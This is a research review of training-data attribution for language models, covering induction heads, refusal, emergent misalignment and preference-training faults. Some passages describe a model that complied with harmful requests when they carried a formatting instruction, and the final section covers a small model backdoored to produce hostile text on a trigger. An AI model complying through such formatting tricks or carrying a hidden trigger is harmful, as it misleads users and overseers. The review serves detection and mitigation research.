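where $f$ is the probe, $\theta_h$ are the head's weights, and $\hat{H}_h$ approximates the curvature of the training loss in those weights alone. This is the standard influence function with the probe as its target metric and every derivative limited to one head. A positive value means that extra weight on $z$ should make the head copy better. Chen and colleagues scored every text in the window, which came to between 819,200 and 1,228,800 texts per model.

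Finally, they retrained the models after duplicating or deleting the top-ranked texts. To delete a text, they blocked its gradient, so that the model learned nothing from it. An error can enter at each of the five steps:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Choose a head | Copying may also depend on other heads or other parts of the network |
| Isolate its weights | The ranking misses texts that help the head by improving an earlier part |
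| Replace the loss with a probe | Copying random tokens may differ from the head's work on real text |
| Compute influence | The formula assumes a settled model and simplifies the curvature |
| Retrain | The selected texts may change the behaviour by some other route |

### How large could these errors be?

A single head may be too small a unit for attribution. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger, so copying had partly moved to them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that ablating the top induction head in a Pythia model of this size harmed a synthetic copying test far more than ablating random heads did. But ablating the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, did at least as much harm as ablating the top head. Attribution to a single head therefore leaves out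 some of the weights that copying needs.

Attribution restricted to the head's weights also leaves out the influence a training text has through earlier parts of the network. An induction head can find the right token only if an earlier head has marked each position with the token before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strength of copying is the product $ab$, where $a = 0.4$ is the quality of these marks and $b = 0.5$ is how well the induction head uses them. One training text raises $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.02, so copying improves from 0.20 to 0.26. Another raises only $b$, by 0.05, so copying improves from 0.20 to 0.22. Attribution restricted to the induction head's weights includes only the changes in $b$, so the texts get scores of 0.008 and 0.02 and are ranked in the wrong order.

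Chen and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They worry that adding up influence along the whole path would introduce a lot of noise and mix texts that train the earlier head with texts that train the induction head. Their choice is reasonable for studying one head, but the result does not fully explain where copying came from.

Inverting the curvature of the head's weights alone makes a similar assumption, that the rest of the network stays fixed while the head adjusts to the new data. Early in training, however, the rest of the network is changing quickly. For the 160-million-parameter model, the window covers only the first 800 training steps, so the model is far from the minimum that the formula assumes, and the long-training argument of Mlodozeniec and colleagues does not apply.

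To make the curvature manageable, Chen and colleagues treated the query and key matrices together as one block, and the value and output matrices each as its own block. They set all interactions between blocks to zero because they considered them negligible, but didn't directly measure the error this introduced.

### What happened when they retrained

In all four models, deleting the top-ranked texts, roughly a tenth of those scored, made the induction head form more slowly or weakened it, and duplicating them made it form faster. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random texts had almost no effect. Using a different probe, the researchers got similar results for the earlier heads that mark each position with the previous token.

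Despite the chain's doubtful assumptions, these results are good evidence that it selects texts that matter to the heads. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues rule out several simpler explanations, including that the formula merely finds repeated phrases. They built a comparison set that matched the selected texts in their inserted two- and three-token phrases, domain and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). Duplicating the selected texts still helped the head more than the comparison set did.

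They also tried a probe that scores only where the head attends. The texts it selected had a weaker effect than those from the full probe, so including the head's output in the score improved the selection. In the smallest model, they checked the induction score against an ablation test, removing the head and measuring how much less the model favoured the correct token. This measure rose during the same part of training as the induction score and ranked the treated and untreated models in the same order.

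The test of random seeds is less informative. The top-ranked texts overlapped heavily between seeds, but a repeatable ranking can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues kept the original Pythia seeds and data order for the retraining runs, which makes a comparison between two runs cleaner but doesn't show how much the effect varies across starting points.

The selected texts changed how fast the head formed, but they were not the only ones that could produce it. Treated and untreated models eventually reached similar induction scores, and the head still developed when the researchers blocked the gradients from a random 95% of the texts in the window. High-influence texts from other parts of training could also replace those in the window. Chen and colleagues similarly describe the head as a collective product of the training data.

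In a follow-up experiment, the researchers had a language model extract patterns from the top-ranked texts and write programs that generate new texts of the same kind. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model's ranking raised the induction score of the 160-million-parameter model from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the larger model's own ranking raised it only to 0.521. Chen and colleagues take the success of the smaller model's patterns as evidence that the same data drive induction heads at every size. That may be right, but a ranking made for a particular head should also be at least as good for that head as a ranking from another model. The larger model's ranking may be worse, or the pattern extraction may have lost more of what was useful in it.

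Chen and colleagues also ranked training texts for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters from another open family, OLMo 2, but they only inspected the top texts and did not retrain the models. The top texts included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and fragments of web-page code, which plausibly exercise an induction head. But *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) collects evidence that gradient-based attribution can respond more to a text's format than to its content. In one case, a search for harmful training data returned lists, bullet points and maths questions. In the smallest Pythia model, the top texts for induction heads differed from those for other heads, which counts against a general preference for structured text. Chen and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the OLMo models.

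### Do the results show that induction heads drive in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying, and in large models as well as small ones. Chen and colleagues say their experiments provide direct causal evidence for this link. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than over the first 50. This score improved when their data changes sped up the development of induction heads and got worse when the changes slowed it.

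But the researchers intervened on the data, not on the heads. The selected texts may have improved the heads, which then improved in-context learning. Or the texts may have separately trained the heads and other parts of the model that use context, so that both scores rose together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders.

Evidence suggests that training text can teach in-context learning without literal repetition. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, studied pairs of phrases that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They continued training GPT-2 models on text where they had replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one. Accuracy on in-context tasks fell by 51% relative to models trained on clean text, compared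 with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Much of the effect remained when they excluded exact repetitions from the phrase pairs. XML files and database records contain many templates and exact repetitions, so duplicating them could train both abilities.

Attributing in-context learning directly to training data also identifies a different kind of text. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023) describes supportive examples in which distant context is unusually hard to use, whereas in a meaningless repeated string, distant context makes the next token easy to predict. But that study started from a finished model, and the most useful texts may change during training.

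### What the in-context learning score measures

Part of the dispute comes from using "in-context learning" for two abilities, one measured by the loss-based score and the other by few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model solves a new problem after seeing several worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures by ablating heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital.

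Some heads score highly both as induction heads and as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy only slightly more than ablating random heads did. But in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss-based score. In models below 160 million parameters, ablating either kind of head affected the loss-based score no more than ablating random heads did.

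That last result complicates Chen and colleagues' explanation, because three of their four models are in this range. If a trained small model keeps its score without its induction heads, those heads may not have been the reason the score improved. But the ablation doesn't rule out a role earlier in training, and other heads may take over when researchers remove the strongest ones. Olsson and colleagues also found that ablating induction heads had large effects in small models, though many of those models had no MLP blocks.

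In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained one 1-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another that got no training signal from any token it could predict by continuing a repeated pair. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, although the model could still read them. At the end of training, the altered model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of the altered model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

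The altered model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that normally require an answer not found in the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts that happened to contain the right answer among their examples, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% to the ordinary model's 15.1%. They also trained a control model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens removed at random. At that point, the control continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the altered model. The altered model therefore lost its ability to copy because of which tokens were removed, not because it had less training signal.

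The loss-based score got worse in the altered model, even though the model could still learn from examples. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only at tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared. The usual score therefore mostly measures copying. A narrow version of Chen and colleagues' claim is quite plausible, since better copying heads should reduce the loss on text that repeats itself, but these results give little support to the broader claim about learning new tasks.

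Adding training text meant to encourage induction heads doesn't reliably improve few-shot learning either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated strings of random tokens into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, while keeping total computation fixed. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than in models trained only on natural text. Scores on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed. In the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as changing a word's case.

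The extra induction activity also seemed to contribute less to performance. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered the simple-task score by 22.6% in the smallest natural-text model, but by only 4.9% in the version trained with forward copying. These figures are noisy, since ablating random heads raised the natural-text model's score by 17%. The copied strings also displaced natural text and made the models worse at predicting ordinary language. The experiment therefore shows that strengthening induction heads through the data is not enough to improve few-shot learning, but not that the heads are useless for it.

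### A control that would separate the two readings

Researchers could test the change in data with and without switching off the induction heads. They would train four small models, two on the original data and two on data with the repetitive texts duplicated. In one model of each pair, they would switch off every head whose induction score starts to rise and keep it off for the rest of training. In the other, they would switch off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Switching off only the strongest induction head would not be enough, because other heads can take over its function.

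Suppose duplicating the texts improves the in-context learning score by 0.10 when induction heads can form. If it still improves the score by 0.08 when they can't, most of the effect doesn't require the heads. If the improvement disappears, the texts produce it only when the heads can form. The researchers should also record few-shot accuracy and the loss at tokens that copying can't predict, since the usual score would probably fall whenever copying fails.

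An experiment that needs less compute could reuse the method of Şahin and colleagues. It would duplicate the same texts but remove the training signal from the copyable tokens in the duplicates. A control run would instead remove the signal from a random set of tokens. If in-context learning still improved while the induction heads formed no faster, the improvement must have come from something else in the texts.

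### Refusal and a weak middle link

Refusal has no well-established circuit comparable to an induction head. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* puts a linear model in the place of the circuit. The researchers studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. From an SAE trained on one of its layers, they kept 75 features whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They used these to predict the log-probability that the model would begin its answer with "I can't". If $X$ holds the features' activity on a set of prompts and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the fitted weights are

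$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small.

They then took 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they trained for one step and measured how $X$ and $Y$ changed. They used these changes to estimate the change in the fitted weights, $\Delta W$, and gave the example an influence score of $\Delta W \cdot W$. The score is positive if the example reinforces the linear model's existing weights, and negative if it works against them.

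Every later result depends on how well the linear model describes refusal. To test this, the researchers chose a cutoff for its predictions and checked them against whether the chat model had refused. The baseline always predicts the more common outcome.

| Prompts | Linear model | Baseline | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% | 5% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% | 13% |
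| Harmful only, balanced | 63.9% | 50.0% | 28% |

On the mixed prompts, the linear model does considerably worse than a simple rule that predicts a refusal for every harmful prompt and an answer for every harmless one, even though its 75 features were chosen to tell these two kinds of prompt apart. Across the researchers' whole dataset, the chat model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones, so the simple rule would be right about 81% of the time.

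Some of its weights are also hard to interpret. In the model for the unbalanced harmful prompts, the largest weight towards refusal, 5.12, belongs to a feature for ordinary requests for information, even though this feature's activity is negatively correlated with refusal in the data. The researchers think this weight offsets other features that push too strongly towards answering. Because the influence score multiplies each change by the existing weight, a change of 0.1 in this feature's weight adds 0.51 to the score, while the same change adds only 0.024 for a feature that responds to stereotyping and has a weight of 0.24. An artefact of the fitting can therefore have a large effect on which training examples look important.

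The target also has error. The phrase "I can't" accounts for about 88% of the chat model's refusals, so the method can miss examples that teach the model to refuse in other words.

### Was the gain from retraining due to the influence scores?

The researchers used the scores to find examples that might teach the model the wrong behavior. An automatic rule flagged 86 examples with a strong influence in the unexpected direction. Separately, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusal examples with the most unexpected scores. They removed 34 in which none of the ten most affected features was both relevant to the request and changing in the right direction. The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model on each version of the data and had another language model judge its answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are derived from the reported precision and recall.

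| Fine-tuning data | Share that are refusals | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 50% | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 114 left after the automatic rule | 46% | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 166 left after human review | 40% | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Removing the 34 reviewed examples raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine prompts out of 200. On a test of 5,000 prompts, scored by the probability of "I can't" instead of by written answers, the gain was 2.4 points. The automatic rule made almost no difference on either test.

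All 34 removed examples were refusals. The full dataset had made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so removing any 34 refusals could have helped. In the table, accuracy rises as the share of refusals falls. The smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps, which leaves a model closer to the original model, the most accurate on this test.

The experiment had no random-removal control. The researchers say they need one, along with more random seeds and a test set that doesn't overlap with the selection prompts, before they can credit the gain to their selection method. A suitable control would remove 34 refusals at random, train for the same number of steps, and repeat this with perhaps 19 different random selections. If the reviewed selection were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19.

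*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* cites earlier work in which LESS, a well-known method that uses gradients to choose fine-tuning data, did not beat random selection when choosing from large pools.

Even a gain over random removal might come from the reviewers' judgement. One influential training example was a refusal of the request "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English". A reviewer might well have questioned it without seeing any influence scores. In another control, reviewers should choose 34 refusals from the text alone. If removing those worked just as well, the linear model would not have helped choose the data.

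### What a final retraining test can validate

If removing the flagged examples did beat these controls, it would show that the procedure picks out examples worth removing. The linear model would still barely beat its baseline, so it still wouldn't be a good description of refusal. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a controlled experiment can show that a change in the data helps without showing that the explanation behind the change was right.

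The induction-head study shows how a retraining test can miss an error. Texts that Chen and colleagues selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others, so a researcher who chose the wrong induction head would probably still select useful texts and pass the test. The error would affect the explanation, which names a particular head, much more than the data selection.

To test a single step, researchers have to change that step, keep the others fixed and see whether the selected texts work less well. Chen and colleagues did this by replacing the full probe with one that measures only attention. The weaker result supports their choice of probe, but it doesn't test the effect of leaving out influence from earlier parts of the network. They could test that by including the earlier head's weights in the calculation and comparing the two selections after retraining.

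A failed retraining test is just as hard to trace to one step. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to use influence functions to reduce toxic language in a small model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. The document scores had mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens and suppressed short toxic stretches during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The first attempt failed because it deleted whole documents, even though the influence scores were useful.

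## Does information from inside the model make data attribution more accurate?

Every attribution method needs a target, which researchers usually take from the model's output, such as the loss on one harmful answer. Several methods from 2026 take it from the model's internal activity instead. They require less knowledge of the model than attribution to a circuit's score, because they need only a direction in the activity and not a full mechanism. Most of the experiments also retrain the model on edited data, which tests whether the internal information improved the ranking of training examples.

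### An internal direction as the target

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentions identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. If data attribution scores training examples by their effect on the loss on this answer, an example can score highly by making any of those words more likely. A text about privacy law might then outrank one that taught the model to be cruel.

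*Concept Influence*, a paper led by the research organisation FAR.AI, replaces the loss with a direction $v$ in the model's activity that stands for a trait such as "evil". The direction can be an SAE feature or come from a probe, a simple classifier that recognises the trait from the activity. The target metric is the amount of activity along that direction,

$$M = v^\top a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activity at one layer while the model processes a test question and answer. The rest of the influence function stays the same.

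The paper also shows how two much simpler methods follow from this one. Let $J_x$ describe how the activity on a text $x$ responds to the parameters, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of training example $z$'s loss with respect to the activity at the same layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target is $J_x^\top v$, and the part of the training gradient that runs through this layer is $J_z^\top g_z$. If we replace the curvature matrix with the identity, the influence of $z$ becomes

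$$-\,v^\top \left(J_x J_z^\top\right) g_z.$$

The matrix in brackets measures carry-over, or how much a change learned on the training text alters the activity on the test text. Replacing it with the identity as well leaves $-v^\top g_z$. Here $-g_z$ is the direction in which the activity would have to move for the model to fit the training answer better. One can estimate this movement as the difference between the activity on the training answer $y$ and the activity on the answer $y'$ that the model would have given itself:

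$$v^\top\left[a(q,y) - a(q,y')\right],$$

where $q$ is the question in the training example. This is projection difference, a method from Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(q,y)$, which only checks how strongly a training example activates the direction.

The paper calls both methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but they are rougher than that term suggests. Setting the carry-over matrix to the identity assumes that whatever the model learns from one text applies equally to every other text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong maths solution pushes the activity 2 units towards "evil" and dangerous medical advice pushes it 1 unit. If a tenth of the first push and eight tenths of the second carry over to questions about revenge, their effects are 0.2 and 0.8, yet projection difference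 ranks the maths solution first. The vector filter can make a further mistake. If a training answer and the model's own answer both have an activity of 5 along the direction, training on the first should change little, but the filter scores it 5.

### Accuracy and speed

The researchers tested these methods on emergent misalignment in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used four datasets (political opinions, medical advice, code and school maths). Half of the examples in each were harmless, and the other half were harmful or wrong. After ranking the examples, they removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and had another model rate its answers for "evil" or sycophancy.

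Concept Influence beat the standard influence function across the datasets and traits. With insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a small subset with high influence scores produced about 10%. The simple methods often did as well or better when the training data resembled the test questions. For example, projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on the opinions and medical datasets. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the maths problems, as one would expect if it ignores how much training on one kind of data carries over to another. In its own summary of *Concept Influence*, FAR.AI recommends the gradient-based methods when the training and test domains differ substantially.

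Concept Influence is no faster than a standard influence function. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for the standard method, excluding the time needed to estimate the curvature in both cases. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter 57, so the twentyfold speed-up that the paper lists among its contributions applies only to the filter. Both of these simpler methods can also run on the original model, so developers can screen data before training on it.

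The researchers grouped the training examples by SAE feature to see what kinds of text each ranking favoured. For the answer about revenge, the standard influence function favoured features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favoured features for conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. Removing the groups favoured by Concept Influence also changed the "evil" score more after retraining. This is better evidence than the paper's observation that the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence. That ratio means little because one score measures a change in loss and the other a change in activity.

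The methods were harder to separate on real instruction data. OpenAssistant is a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training a 7-billion-parameter base model on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest produced the same instruction-following score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than the standard influence function on subsets larger than 10%, and slightly worse on very small subsets, though that difference was within the error bars. All of these "evil" scores are low, so the methods differ by only a point or two.

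### Matching a change in behaviour to training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a fault that arose unintentionally during training. The open model OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, in which it learned from pairs of accepted and rejected answers to prefer the accepted ones. Before preference training, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

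Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for the responsible pairs in three steps:

1. Take a prompt on which the two versions of the model behave differently. Run both answers through the earlier version and subtract the average activity on the refusal from the average activity on the harmful answer. Average these differences over 150 such prompts to get one vector for the change in behaviour.
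2. For each training pair, subtract the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the accepted one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vector and the behaviour vector.

The second step resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own. Adding the behaviour vector to the earlier model's activity made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the vector had captured something quite specific. Many of the top-ranked pairs looked mislabelled, because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

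The researchers then edited the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63% on 120 real user prompts. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut the rate by 78% but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Both edits made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

They compared the probe with random removal, a gradient-based method adapted from LESS, and another language model that rated how toxic each answer was. The probe's ranking gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the gradient method and the language model both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the language model, not counting the cost of building the probe. The probe and the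 gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so neither had more examples of the behaviour.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from choosing four of the 20 language models that had supplied the data and removing every pair that contained an answer by any of them. The best choice of four came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity. The 84% isn't directly comparable with the 63%, because removing four models would eliminate about 37% of the pairs if all 20 appeared equally often, whereas 30,000 pairs are only 8%.

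### Attribution without internal features

Influence functions also use information from inside the model, because they depend on its gradients, but they don't need an interpretable direction. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, tested how well data attribution works without one.

They improved the target in a different way. After fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, they collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They then weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average for that question. If the average was 5, an answer scoring 2 had a weight of −3 and one scoring 8 had a weight of +3. Features common to both answers, such as being in English or giving advice, tend to cancel out, leaving mostly what distinguishes the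 misaligned answers from the aligned ones.

The researchers ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on this target and ran every retraining test 12 times, combining four random starting points with three data orders. The model trained on all the advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

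The researchers also ranked the data by estimated influence and trained separate models on each tenth. The misalignment rate tended to rise with estimated influence, though not at every step. Compared with a random tenth, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth and about 20 points lower for the least influential.

They also ranked the data with WildGuard, an outside classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the examples it judged most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it judged least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. WildGuard had labelled every example unsafe, so the ranking depended on small differences in its confidence. Another language model rated the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. Its ratings correlated moderately with influence but were less effective for selecting data.

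One of the most influential examples told a digital marketer to avoid all courses, post randomly on social media and hope for the best, while one of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But the scores also partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task of giving bad career advice. A model trained on only the least influential 20% of examples gave such advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all of them.

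Influence also depended on the model. When the researchers filtered data for OLMo, scores from other models helped, but OLMo's own scores generally worked better. The same was true for a Qwen and a Llama model. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings, while rankings from two training runs of the same model typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A text classifier gives every model the same ranking, so it cannot capture these differences even if it recognises harm well.

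### Can an outside reader do as well?

WildGuard did much better when the researchers mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. It had a 0.9998 probability of ranking a random bad example above a random good one, compared with 0.9171 for the influence function. Yet removing the influence function's top 20% left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though more of WildGuard's selections were bad advice. The influence function was better at choosing the bad advice that contributed most to the misalignment.

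In a similar test, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that a language model that only read and scored each training example clearly outperformed two methods that use activity inside the model being trained. The first, the activation method, compares how training examples and test questions change that activity between the original and fine-tuned versions of the model. The second, a probe, recognises the behaviour from the activity. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained a version of OLMo 3 7B.

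| Method of removal | Risky advice among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model | 5,837 | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference between random removal and the influence function is about the size of the sampling error, before counting variation between training runs. The activation method removed fewer pieces of risky advice than the influence function did, but left only half as much misalignment. Like the EleutherAI result, this suggests that some bad examples matter more than others, but here the activation method seems to have found them and the influence function didn't. The studies used different data and targets, so it is hard to tell why the influence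 function did worse in this one.

In these mixed datasets, the main task is to separate good examples from bad ones, which a reader can attempt from the text alone. An outside classifier therefore closes most or all of the gap. It does less well when every example is bad, because the labels no longer help and the remaining differences depend partly on the model. The preference data fell in between, because a reader could recognise harmful answers but still had to judge which of many toxic pairs taught the particular behaviour.

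All the methods can fail if the behaviour doesn't depend on a small set of examples. Rosser and Lee also studied seven habits that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo on 25,000 examples of general instruction data, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples with the same kinds of methods and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most habits, no method did reliably better than random removal, and refusal was the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet the model still told users this after they removed 10% of the data. All the habits except refusal also appeared when they trained the model only on coding problems.

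Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any instruction data brings out. If so, the failure of filtering doesn't show that the rankings are inaccurate. Thousands of examples may each contribute slightly, so removing any tenth of them would have little effect. A method that always returns a top ten would return one even then, whether or not it uses information from inside the model.

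### Dividing credit with one formula

ExPLAIND, the method of Eichin and colleagues, uses internal information differently. Instead of choosing an internal target, it splits the model's output into small contributions. The contribution of example $k$ through parameter $i$ at training step $s$ is

$$\psi_{s,i,k} = \phi^{\text{test}}_{s,i}\;\phi^{\text{train}}_{s,i,k}.$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the parameter, averaged over the path from the parameter's old value to its new one. The second is the part of the parameter's change at that step that comes from the example, including the example's effect from earlier steps that persists in the optimiser's running average of gradients.

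Suppose that a model has two training examples and two layers, and that the contributions summed over all steps are as follows:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Example B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The right column is a data explanation and the bottom row is a component explanation. Both would add up to the same total even if the four contributions were random numbers, so one explanation can't be used to check the other. Each has to be tested with its own experiment.

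ExPLAIND's component scores did well when used to prune an image classifier. With 70% to 99% of the weights deleted, accuracy was similar to that of the standard pruning method, even though the standard method retrains the network after each round of deletions and the ExPLAIND version used no retraining.

ExPLAIND's data scores did poorly on the linear datamodelling score, a test in which researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and measure the correlation between the actual outputs and those the data scores predicted. On a two-class image task, ExPLAIND scored 0.06 and TRAK and TracIn each scored 0.05, all too low to be of much use. On handwritten digits, TRAK did better than ExPLAIND except when only a thousandth of the data was missing. Eichin and colleagues explain that their scores describe one particular training run, whereas the test concerns the average run, and that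 they did not design the method to give causal explanations.

In their most convincing use of the formula, the researchers trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network memorised its training examples by about step 800 but didn't solve all the unseen ones until step 1,939. The scores suggested that the middle layers first learned a general way to represent the numbers, and that the input and output layers adjusted to it later. In an additional experiment, the researchers copied the trained attention layer and the first of the two linear layers after it into a network with otherwise random parameters. This network solved unseen problems within 200 steps, without a memorisation phase. The result supports the account of the layers, because the copied layers could have failed to help, but it doesn't test which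 training examples produced them.

The computing resources needed for the full calculation also limit what the method can explain in larger models. For a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues used 37 saved checkpoints, simulated one batch of training data at each, and summed over the data before calculating the scores. The results showed learning shift from the MLP layers towards the attention layers after about step 60,000, but did not rank individual documents.

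### Two sources of evidence or a better target?

Most of the gain from Concept Influence seems to come from a better description of what the researchers want to explain. The correlations between the methods' rankings support this. Across the four datasets, the three methods that use the "evil" direction generally agreed more with each other than the two simple ones agreed with the standard influence function, even though only one of the three uses gradients. Concept Influence and the standard influence function differ only in their target, yet on most of the datasets their scores correlated at only about 0.37 to 0.45. The EleutherAI study obtained useful rankings by improving the target with scored answers, which requires no interpretable direction. Comparing that target with Concept Influence on the same data would show how much the direction adds.

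The researchers supply the direction, and the formula then finds training examples that should increase activity along it, so the ranking is not independent evidence that the direction represents the intended trait. If the "evil" direction partly represented an aggressive tone, aggressive examples would rank highest and appear to confirm that the direction represented evil. The retraining test protects against this because another model judges the answers without using the direction.

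Combining evidence would mean using two rankings that can disagree, for example by averaging them. Suppose that each ranking has a correlation of $r$ with the true effects of the training examples, and that the rankings have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If both use scores on the same standardised scale, the correlation of their average with the truth is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

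With $r = 0.5$, averaging raises the correlation to about 0.60 when $\rho = 0.4$, but only to 0.51 when $\rho = 0.9$. Because the correlations in the FAR.AI experiments are moderate, combining gradient scores with projections could give a real gain, but replacing one target with another doesn't produce it.

Internal activity can also make attribution more accurate by providing a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) assigns the training examples to many overlapping random subsets. For each subset, it fits a small correction that uses the frozen model's activity to adjust the model's output, so that the model predicts the subset better while changing little on other data. It then measures how each correction changes the model's predictions on a test text and solves for the few training examples that best explain the pattern. For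 language models trained from scratch, with up to 1.38 billion parameters, *STRIDE* had the highest linear datamodelling score of the methods compared and was more than 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives. No step requires a named feature or a circuit, so the gain doesn't depend on understanding the mechanism. The method assumes that only a few examples matter for each prediction, which may not hold for habits like those that Rosser and Lee studied.

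Interpretable features have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know which behaviour to look for. *Concept Influence* reports a small test in which researchers trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. Without using the trigger, they compared the model's features before and after this training and kept those that had changed most. Attribution to these features separated the trigger examples from the harmless ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. The researchers scored the results against known labels and did not retrain the model.

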